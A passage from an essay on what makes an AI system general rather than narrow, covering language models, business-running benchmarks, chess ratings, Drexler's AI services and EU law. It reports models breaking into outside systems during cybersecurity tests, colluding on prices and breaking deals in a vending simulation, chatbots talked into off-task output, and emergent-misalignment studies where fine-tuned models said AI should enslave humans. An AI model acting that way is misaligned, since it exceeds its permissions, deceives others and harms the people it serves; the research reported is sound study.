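In their argument, AlphaGo+++ can doubt the importance of Go only because, unlike the original AlphaGo, it already knows about other things. If reflection on goals follows from the ability to change frames, then the loss of a fixed goal is an effect of breadth. So even if they are right that no general system would keep a trivial goal for long, keeping or dropping such a goal would not make a system narrow or general.

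### Choosing one's own goals as part of the meaning of AGI

Some researchers go further and make self-chosen goals a condition of general intelligence. Deutsch (2019), a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, gives the fullest case in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, prefer an interesting continuation to a winning one, or invent a new game. Engineers improved chess programs by confining their search ever more tightly to lines that lead to a fixed goal. People, however, create, criticise and improve their objectives as they think, just as they do with other ideas. Fixing the objective in advance therefore puts some ideas out of reach.

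Deutsch also predicts that the more someone forces a mind's creativity into a single obsession, the worse it will be at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is that prehistoric societies barely changed, which he attributes to cultures that crushed every new idea. But those cultures suppressed new methods as well as new aims. A paperclip maximizer would have every reason to welcome a new method, so the comparison is weak evidence about a mind that is free in everything except its final goal. If Deutsch is nonetheless right, a fixed goal causes narrowness but is not part of its definition.

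Deutsch has kept to this view. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether a future GPT-8 would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that it would.

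A second group argues from biology. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), which compares definitions of AGI, quotes one that requires a truly general AI to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". The definition comes from *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), in which Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an organism might find for the things around it, that algorithms therefore can't deal with such uses, and that current, algorithmic methods can't produce true AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger adds that living things can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from outside.

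The point about uses is an argument about breadth, and its premise is sound. But a system can find a plan without starting from a list of them. AIXI at a keyboard would have no such list, yet some sequences of keys would still carry out plans nobody had thought of.

*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes a still more radical position, which drops the separation between goals and intelligence. On this view, a system's purpose is what it does, and its body, surroundings and goals together make up its task, so nobody can change its goal without changing something else. But we can still compare what two systems are able to do, as with the chess engines that play to win and to lose.

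These writers can reasonably use the word this way, since anyone who wants to build an artificial person, as Deutsch does, has good reason to care more about independence than about range. But if "general" requires self-chosen goals, then a robot that could master any science and act anywhere in order to win at chess is not general, and we need another word for the enormous difference between it and AlphaZero. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on LessWrong, counts a mind as general if it can make good plans for a very broad range of goals in arbitrary domains, whether or not it holds those goals itself. A paperclip maximizer could meet this criterion while still caring only about paperclips, because it could plan for other people's goals, such as a client's wedding, in exchange for wire.

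The opposite case is the chess engine with three goals, altered so that each morning it reviews its recent games and picks its own goal for the day. It needs no human to tell it what to pursue, but it is as narrow as before. Deutsch would surely answer that this is not real choice, because the engine has no idea why anyone might prefer one aim to another. To understand that, it would need to know about boredom, pride, children and the other ways people spend their time, which are all outside the domain of chess.

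## Language models: one training objective, many domains

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text about boredom, pride, children and nearly everything else people have written about. They are the broadest AI systems in wide use, so they are a good test of whether a system's goal or its domain makes it general. But people use "the model's goal" to mean three different things, and the test works only if we distinguish them.

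When a car dealership puts a chatbot on its website, the model's training objective, its instructed task and the purpose of the product are three different things. The training objective is the quantity that the developer trained the model to improve, before the dealership rented it. The instructed task is whatever the dealership specifies in its hidden instructions, such as answering questions about cars. The dealership's purpose for the product is to sell cars. The dealership could have the same model teach French by replacing the instructions, without further training. None of the three has to be a final goal of the model, and nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's training which final goals it has, if any.

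We can't tell how many domains a language model is competent in from the fact that its training objective is only to predict the next word, or that a product uses it only for customer service.

### Why predicting the next word takes so much knowledge

Developers first train a network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training penalizes it by

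loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three bits, and certainty costs nothing. The training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the whole text. That average is a single number, but lowering it takes many kinds of knowledge:

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
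| 17 × 23 = | 391 | Arithmetic |
| The tenant must give thirty days' written | notice | Contracts |
| 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. d4 | cxd4 | Chess openings |
| The telephone rang at three, and all the next day she felt | tired | Sleep |

Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is one token. A network that has learned only that the product in the first row has three digits might spread its probability evenly over the 900 possibilities, for a loss of 9.8 bits. A network that can multiply might give 391 a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Learning to multiply therefore reduces the loss wherever the text contains a product, just as learning about leases does wherever it contains a lease, so the developer doesn't need a separate objective for each subject.

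A language model's breadth comes from the text it is trained on. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, whose chess program appears below, mention earlier networks that learned to play well by predicting the next token in chess data. Such a network has the same training objective as a language model, but its data contains nothing about leases or sleep, so it is as narrow as other chess programs.

*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a blog post about the early language model GPT-3, suggests that a system could hardly learn a broad domain without being trained to model all of it. Almost every stone on a Go board affects who wins, so the result of the game is a useful training signal. Most of the world has little to do with paperclips, so a system that learned only from the number of paperclips it made would probably never acquire the concept of a dog. GPT-3 could write stories and poems because its objective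 was to model its whole domain. The author has low confidence in the argument, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a paperclip maximizer might need one objective to learn about the world and another to direct its actions. A general system could still have a single goal, since it could acquire that goal after learning about the world.

The post also expressed doubt that anyone could specify how such a model should behave after training. Developers have since made a good deal of progress. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3 and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters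 to those from the original with 175 billion. The smaller version almost certainly contained less knowledge, so the training mostly made its knowledge easier to use.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which improves the model's skill as well as its behavior. A finished model has therefore had several training objectives, one after another, but it gets most of its breadth from the first.

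### One job and one number

Once a model follows instructions, anyone can give it a single goal in a sentence. A sentence like "Take the passenger to the airport" usually specifies the result and leaves most of the means open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how some of its models had broken into real outside systems while pursuing tasks in cybersecurity tests.

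Running a shop is a more ordinary example. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. The model can search the internet, email suppliers, move goods from storage to the machine and keep notes. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

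The score is one number, as in chess, but it depends on a long list of skills:

| What the business needs | Skill or knowledge |
|---|---|
| Products that people will buy in this street and season | Consumer tastes, weather |
| Wholesalers that stock them | Research, business letters |
| Protection from suppliers that overcharge or switch the goods | Market prices, detecting fraud |
| Lower prices from honest suppliers | Negotiation |
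| A full machine when a delivery is late or a supplier closes | Forecasting, logistics |
| A fair answer to customers who demand refunds | Customer service |
| Enough cash for the next order | Bookkeeping |
| The same plan in November as in March | Note-taking, long-term planning |

In late September 2026 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87. Andon Labs found that the leading models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model made about a quarter of that, using many skills at a moderate level.

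The model's list of tools is short and fixed, like a list of chess moves, but an e-mail can contain anything. In a version of the test with several competing machines, the models could write to one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices when they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The test had no command for forming a cartel or cheating on one, and the models needed only e-mail and some knowledge of how people do business.

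Running a real shop adds further demands. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic used newer Claude models, none specially trained to run a shop. The company added software for tracking customers, showed the model what each item had cost, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

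The remaining mistakes came from several domains. A staff member proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and a second model, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to employ people. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The models were told to run a profitable shop, but their earlier training still affected how they did it.

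The robot driver that hires a human was a thought experiment, but by August 2026 an AI model did have authority over human workers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy, which it had written itself.

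### Choosing the business as well

In November 2026 Andon Labs removed most of the remaining structure with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models must think of their own business ideas and make as much profit as they can from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and web hosting. The rules forbade unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

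All three models had the same goal but pursued it in very different trades. Claude's businesses sold same-day funeral programmes, and energy-code reports for builders who needed permits. Other businesses had names such as Santa Picked Up, Translated by Tomorrow and Gathered Portrait.

| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
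| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Every business lost money. Astra came first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Three days is a short time to judge a new company, since most human founders would also be losing money by then. The results are therefore weak evidence of how good the models are at business, but better evidence of breadth, because the models could set up real companies in trades nobody had chosen for them.

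### Chess again

There is no narrow champion at running shops, but there are many at chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings for two leading general models and for QUEEN, a much smaller model that they had built for chess:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median grandmaster, in fast games on the website Lichess | 2730 |

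Chess ratings predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. QUEEN's lead of 496 points over Gemini-3.1-Pro gives it an expected score of 0.95, although the general model has roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

Dedicated chess engines are stronger still, and the best are far better than any human. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, gives Stockfish a rating of 3,653. That rating comes from a list with its own scale, so we can't compare it directly with the other ratings.

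Newer models have not closed the gap. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, rated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 in mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Gemini's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. These estimates are rough, since Gemini's is based on 13 games and Fable's on 11. They also depend heavily on the method, as the leaderboard rates GPT-5.6-Sol almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do. Progress has still been fast. In December 2025, only one of the models rated in *LLM CHESS* (2025) played better than the average chess.com user.

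Language models also sometimes attempt illegal moves, which AlphaZero never plays because it sets their probability to zero. Fable's moves were legal on the first attempt 98.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about half of 40-move games. This weakness comes with breadth, because the model can output any text, so it can also resign, offer a draw, or discuss the game.

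*Game Arena* (2026), which reports contests between language models, found that the gaps between models appear mainly after the opening. Training on text would produce this pattern, because people have written a great deal about openings, while most middlegame positions have never occurred before. Differences in the models' ability to calculate could also produce it. A later report from the same project, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), covers ten games, including chess, draughts, four in a row, and dots and boxes. The tables for these four each rate 39 models. The same general models play all of these games, whereas DeepMind had to train a new instance of AlphaZero for each game.

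QUEEN combines the two kinds of system by connecting a chess network to a small language model. The network has 240 million parameters and, like other engines, can choose a grandmaster's move but can't discuss it, because it outputs only moves and the chances of a win, draw or loss. The language model had little or no special training in chess, and such models often pick worse moves than an engine even though they discuss them fluently. QUEEN's builders trained the connection on questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check. The combined model then explained positions in words, searched ahead from its best candidate moves, and trained on the improved explanations. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

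### Narrow products and broad models

Most companies that use a language model want it for one purpose. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found that its ChatGPT-based chatbot would write computer code for them, and that one visitor got it to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. A month later, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* (2024), the parcel company DPD's chatbot wrote a poem about how useless the company was.

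Companies can prevent much of this with stricter instructions and filters that block unrelated requests. A well-filtered chatbot that can only discuss cars is a narrow system, because its users can't reach the model's other abilities. The model itself is as broad as before, and a clever request may still get past the filter.

Further training on one task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and it sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

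Training on secure code, as a control, had no such effect. Neither did a second control, training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself, and the model seems to have learned something more general from the deceit, such as how a malicious assistant behaves.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters was susceptible. The same group reports in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) that they could train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave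 normally only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, traces the effect in GPT-4o partly to an internal feature that is active on text about morally dubious characters, and reports that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

These experiments measure how a model behaves, not how capable it is, and a model that gives malicious medical advice can still multiply. Long training on one subject can also make a network worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that has learned many subjects together doesn't store them separately, so changing how it handles one may change how it handles the rest.

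### Making a narrow model on purpose

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines how engineers could build models that are strong in one domain and weak elsewhere. Such models would be cheaper to run and perhaps safer. Training a new network only on that domain, the obvious method, can fail when a skill depends on simpler ones.

They demonstrated the problem with artificial tasks where a network must determine whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the set has 12 bits. A network that uses only 11 of them does no better than guessing, so partial progress doesn't improve its score. A network that trains on 12 bits alone may have to find the correct set among 4,096 possible ones. If it also trains on four groups of three bits, it can learn each group quickly and then only has to combine four answers. In experiments with tasks of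 this kind, networks learned the hardest task much faster when they trained on a broad mixture, and some needed the mixture to learn it at all. Training on many tasks may therefore be necessary even for a model that is meant to do only one of them well.

The other method is to start with a general model and remove what the narrow task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on simple image classifiers and on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They wanted to keep only the language model's ability to predict Python code. They estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the task, deleted the parts that contributed least and retrained the rest. This worked better than distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate a large one. But the wanted and unwanted skills often shared parts of the network, so they could not be fully separated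 by deleting parts. The researchers had partial success with a penalty during training that pushes unneeded parts towards zero and gathers the desired skill into the parts that remain.

### How European law draws the line

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a model's abilities, rather than its purpose, determine whether the rules for general-purpose AI models apply to it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A broad model sold only as a car salesman would still be a general-purpose model. The model's goals, and who sets them, are not part of the definition.

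"Wide range" is hard to measure, so the European Commission offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or produce images or video from text. The Commission treats this only as an indication, because a large model can still be narrow. It gives examples of models that don't count as general-purpose even if their training exceeded the threshold, including models for transcribing speech, playing chess or video games, and simulating the weather.

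The transcription model can generate text on any subject that people talk about, so it satisfies the rule of thumb. But given a lecture on contract law, it can only write down the words. The Commission is right to call it narrow, because it can transcribe speech on any subject without being competent in that subject.

A general-purpose model that has been fine-tuned for a new task usually still counts in law as the same model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

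### Who does the adapting

Some researchers think these models are still narrow, because people do most of the work of fitting them to each task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, "inherently incomplete" and describes them more as a base for fine-tuning than as general problem solvers.

Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that making models larger has produced a broader kind of narrow intelligence. Large models can handle an extremely wide range of tasks, but Kriuk holds that a general system should also adapt to new tasks without human help and be able to change its own structure when a problem demands it. When a language model takes on a new task, a person usually still has to choose the wording of the prompt, the examples for fine-tuning or the documents to retrieve.

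His point about structure is weaker. He observes that a large language model does not turn into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem suits one better. People don't either, but they can draw one on paper or write a program, and a language model with access to a computer can write the program too.

The point about human help has more evidence behind it. Anthropic lists the procedures it imposed on its shopkeeper among its most effective changes, and people still had to stack the shelves and rescue the models from awkward situations with customers. But a new human employee also gets instructions, software and a list of procedures, and nobody concludes that the employee's intelligence is narrow. Kriuk argues that people do the adapting, but they did little of it in the *Million-Bench* test. The models had to choose and run their businesses without human help,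 although they did it badly.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) separated the change that fine-tuning makes inside a model into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. Across many tasks, the constant part accounted for most of the improvement, so a simpler method that adds one fixed vector to each layer could achieve most of the gain. A constant adjustment can't contain much knowledge of medicine or law, so the paper concludes that the expertise was already in the model and that adaptation only brings it out.

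This is a good answer to the charge that people supply the competence, but it raises another doubt, because bringing out old expertise is not the same as learning a new domain. Alice, the newcomer who memorised her routes through the town, would look very much like Beth, who studied the map, if Alice had memorised a few million routes. A model trained on most of what people have written has an enormous number of routes, and few subjects are left on which to test whether it also has a map. What it learns on the job may not last either, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy suggests.

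## Drexler's AI services: breadth from many narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a growing collection of task-focused systems, including some that build new ones. No single agent would need to pursue one goal across all domains. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and based it on a division between learning, which happens at the developer, and the work the finished system does. For example, a language model that forgets what it learned on the job can still improve when its developer trains a new version.

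### Services that build services

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating a page is a service, and so is finding the edge of the road for a program that steers a car. Most large services use smaller ones.

Drexler points out that people use "intelligent" for two things. They call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she knows little, and they call an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. A drug that stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories would not make his solutions less brilliant. Learning and competence are closely tied in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. AlphaZero's learning algorithm, for example, is separate from the trained players it produces.

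Learning can therefore be one of the services. When a client needs a skill that no existing service has, a development service can gather data, train a new system, test it and add it to the collection, without changing itself. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to add skills, so he treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to "general" in AGI. This ability distinguishes his collection from a program made of a thousand board games, which has a fixed list of moves.

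A large collection needs some way to find the right service for a task. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers and comparing them by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose the first number measures how much a task depends on structural mechanics and the second how much it depends on law. Checking a bridge design against the building code might be (4, 3). A stress-analysis service at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to the task, a contract-drafting service at (0, 1) has 0.6, and a code-checking service at (3, 4) has 0.96, so the task goes to the code checker. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of this space. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a development service, which covers a wider area but is slower and costs more.

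### Building a bridge

Drexler describes how such services could handle engineering design in general. Suppose a town council uses them to get cars and bicycles across a river.

| Service | What it does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Asks about traffic, floods, money and appearance | What the bridge is for and what they can spend |
| Specification | Turns the answers into loads, spans, clearances and a cost limit | Whether the figures express what they meant |
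| Design search | Proposes a design, simulates it in wind and flood, scores it and tries again | Which designs to look at more closely |
| Criticism | Looks for ways in which a design could fail | How much risk to accept |
| Approval model | Predicts what residents would object to | Whose objections should count |
| Construction planning | Orders steel and schedules crews and machines | Which design to build and when to start |
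| Monitoring | Reads sensors on the finished bridge and sends the data to the developers | When to repair or close it |

Construction planning is an addition to Drexler's scheme, which deals mainly with design. Each row would contain many narrower services, because calculating the stress in a girder has little in common with predicting how soil will settle. If the riverbed were an unusual clay that no existing simulation covered, a development service would have to build a new one.

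Only the people want a bridge. Each service's final goal is to complete its own task, so the stress-analysis service is finished when it returns its figures. Drexler expects people to keep making the important decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and long-term plans rarely need an answer within seconds. He makes an exception for tasks such as missile defence, where a human would be too slow.

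An adviser could still manipulate the council, depending on how its developers train it. Suppose design A would be worth 100 to the town but has only a 40% chance of acceptance, while design B would be worth 60 and has a 90% chance. An adviser trained to get results would score A at 0.4 × 100 = 40 and B at 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it would recommend B. It could score even higher by frightening the council into accepting A. Drexler proposes training the adviser on what each design would be worth if the council built it, which is 100 for A and 60 for B. The chance of acceptance then no longer affects the score, so the adviser can't raise it by persuading the council.

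### Which part is general?

No single service in the table is general, but the collection is, provided its development services work well enough to extend it to domains nobody had prepared it for. It would be broad like AIXI, but with thousands of small goals instead of a single final goal. Drexler objects to treating such a collection as one agent, because a client can consult one service and then its competitor, and some services have opposite aims, such as proposing designs and finding fault with them.

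It is harder to say which part would handle an open-ended request. The council might do better to run a ferry, or to build a school on the far bank so that fewer families need to cross. A service that searches only among bridges can't find these solutions. Either the council or a coordinating service has to think of them, and whichever does is working in the real-world domain.

Drexler thinks that coordinating tasks requires only a little of the knowledge used in the tasks themselves, just as the manager of a chemical plant need not be the best chemist. Ngo, who is sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions, replies in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that combining modules to perform well in new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. Ngo seems right about requests like this one. A coordinator has to know something about ferries, schools and family routines to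 see that they matter, though it doesn't need to know much about any of them. Even if engineers divided the coordinator into narrower services, some part of the system would still have to connect the school with the bridge.

### Race cars and buses

Drexler's proposal also challenges the distinction between goal and breadth. He observes that a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because improving a machine for one task removes whatever the task doesn't need. In simple terms, the engineers maximize

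value = performance on the task − λ × resources used

where λ is the price they put on computation, memory and time. If teaching a route planner about poetry uses two units of memory and doesn't improve its routes, the engineers will leave poetry out at any price above zero. Stronger optimization therefore makes the system narrower. Drexler jokes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Their training data limits them as well, since no system could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language.

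If this is right, a bounded task usually comes with bounded data, resources and competence. People who call a system narrow because of its goal would then usually be right that it is narrow, even if their reason was wrong. Chess engines and route planners fit this pattern.

A task can be bounded in several ways. "Translate this sentence" specifies what counts as success, when the job ends and what kind of output the system may produce. The paperclip maximizer's goal is just as simple, but it has no end and allows any means. When engineers set a bounded task, they usually limit both the goal and the available actions, and those limits make the system narrow.

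Even then, the system's knowledge may be broad. Drexler's example is translation, which goes better when the translator knows about sport, chemistry and human motives. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns in the network whatever language they were in. Drexler finds this reassuring, because the network can know a great deal and still only translate. But training language models on one task, predicting text, prepared them for many others, which is a reason for caution. Penalizing a system for using resources removes only the abilities that don't help with its task, and wanted and unwanted skills often share parts of a network. A narrow system needs fewer resources when its task is bounded, but training on a bounded task may still produce a system with broad abilities.

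### What specialists lose

In 2019 Drexler doubted that one system could usefully learn everything. He asked what inputs and what measure of success would suit conversation, driving and AI research, when neural networks were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. Predicting text turned out to be one measure that covers many subjects. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from 2023, criticises him for neglecting foundation models and leaving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, but excuses him because his report appeared two months before GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

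When narrow systems are trained separately, each misses some of what it could have learned from the others' domains. Drexler's partial answer was to share components between systems. A driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a shared component that had learned about people in many settings could help the car. This works when developers know which knowledge to share. They don't need to know this for a language model that learns about roads and playgrounds from the same text.

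*Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, raises another objection. A "big switch" could send each task to the right narrow system, but most researchers consider this inadequate because it doesn't integrate different kinds of thinking as people routinely do. In the bridge project, a heavier deck needs deeper foundations, which would close the river to boats for longer and might lose the project its majority on the council. A switch could send the deck design to one system and the boat traffic to another, but neither would weigh the heavier deck against the risk of losing that majority. According to the article, people will do this work by coordinating a coalition of narrow systems and taking over when one can't handle a task.

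*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, uses invented numbers to show how much depends on combining specialists well. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored up to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose also that the first three minds below take equal effort to build:

| Mind | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
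| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, badly joined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Social and spatial specialists, perfectly joined | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

If the two systems are joined badly, the pair is weaker than the social specialist alone, while a perfect join makes it 20 times as powerful. A commenter on the post gives the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing his crew. Good methods exist for combining several predictions of the same thing, but they don't cover how a shipwright's advice should affect a visit to court.

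Drexler's design services are better than a bare switch because they work from a common specification and revise their proposals repeatedly. This lets them trade the weight of the deck against the time the river is closed, but they can make such trade-offs only between considerations that somebody has put into the specification.

### Handing over the whole job

The council may just want a bridge, without having to answer questions and compare options. In a 2016 essay on "tool AIs", systems that only advise, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would displace them because agents are worth more when they don't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose their own experiments, data and calculations. Ngo likewise expects pressure to take people out of the process, and sees a dilemma for Drexler, since powerful services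 are hard to make safe one by one and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Drexler thinks there is little incentive to build such agents if a collection of services can do everything they could. Demand so far supports Gwern's view, since developers now sell models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and Andon Labs has put one in charge of a shop and its staff. People have more reason to stay involved when a mistake could make a bridge collapse. Even so, a council that approved whatever its adviser recommended would be making the decision in name only.

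### Societies of small models

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose something similar to Drexler's collection, mainly to save energy and improve reasoning. They would replace the single giant model with a "society" of small language models, each superhuman in one domain, and a small general-purpose model would coordinate them. To evaluate a new drug, the coordinator would send the legal questions to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, and the specialists would reconcile their findings. Only the models needed for a question would run, and some could run on a phone.

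Each specialist would learn from an explicit map of its field, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links. One link might run from a drug to the enzyme it blocks, and another from that enzyme to the hormone it breaks down. Software can follow a chain of links to produce a practice question with a known answer. Belova and colleagues argue that large models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where rigorous structures of this kind already existed. The case for checkable practice questions is good, but the claim about large models looks too strong given how fast they are improving in other fields.

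They expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains specialists and a better coordinator. The pace would depend on how quickly someone could map new fields, and it is hard to imagine a map for persuading a town council. The coordinator itself has to be broad, because it must identify what a question is about before dividing it. It would cover many domains shallowly and leave detailed work to the specialists.

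### Teams of copies

Many current products divide a job among several agents, with one planning the work, others doing parts of it and another checking the results. These products resemble Drexler's collection of narrow services, but their agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions. In Anthropic's shop, for example, the shopkeeper and the chief executive were both Claude models.

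Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* were already arguing about this in 2023. One pointed out that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, and that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models instead of a modular economy of services. The poster replied that specialisation could still develop, since human labour is highly divided even though human assistants can do almost anything. That is a fair description of today's teams of agents, in which each agent does one part of the work but is as broad as the whole team. The stress-analysis service in Drexler's collection can only analyse stresses, but a copy of Claude that spends the morning checking a bridge could plan a wedding in the afternoon.

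Copies are also less useful for checking one another because they tend to have the same gaps, which may be why neither of Anthropic's two models objected to the onion contract. Drexler wanted independent critics with different training and knowledge. But one of the readers reported that a new session of GPT-4 could still spot rule-breaking text from an earlier session, because it hadn't seen the prompt that had tricked the first one. The same reader recommended using another company's model as the checker.

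Current systems come closer to Drexler's picture when a general model calls narrow programs, for example using Stockfish to choose a chess move or a structural simulator to find the load on a girder. These programs are services in his sense and are usually better at their tasks than the model that calls them. But that model is a single system trained on nearly every subject, which Drexler found hard to imagine in 2019.

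## Scoring breadth: the ten-ability definition of AGI and its critics

People now say that particular AI systems are general, which is hard to check without a measure of breadth. Legg and Hutter's score adds up performance in every computable environment, so nobody can calculate it exactly. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more practical measure. *A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult, where 100% means AGI.

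### Ten abilities worth ten points each

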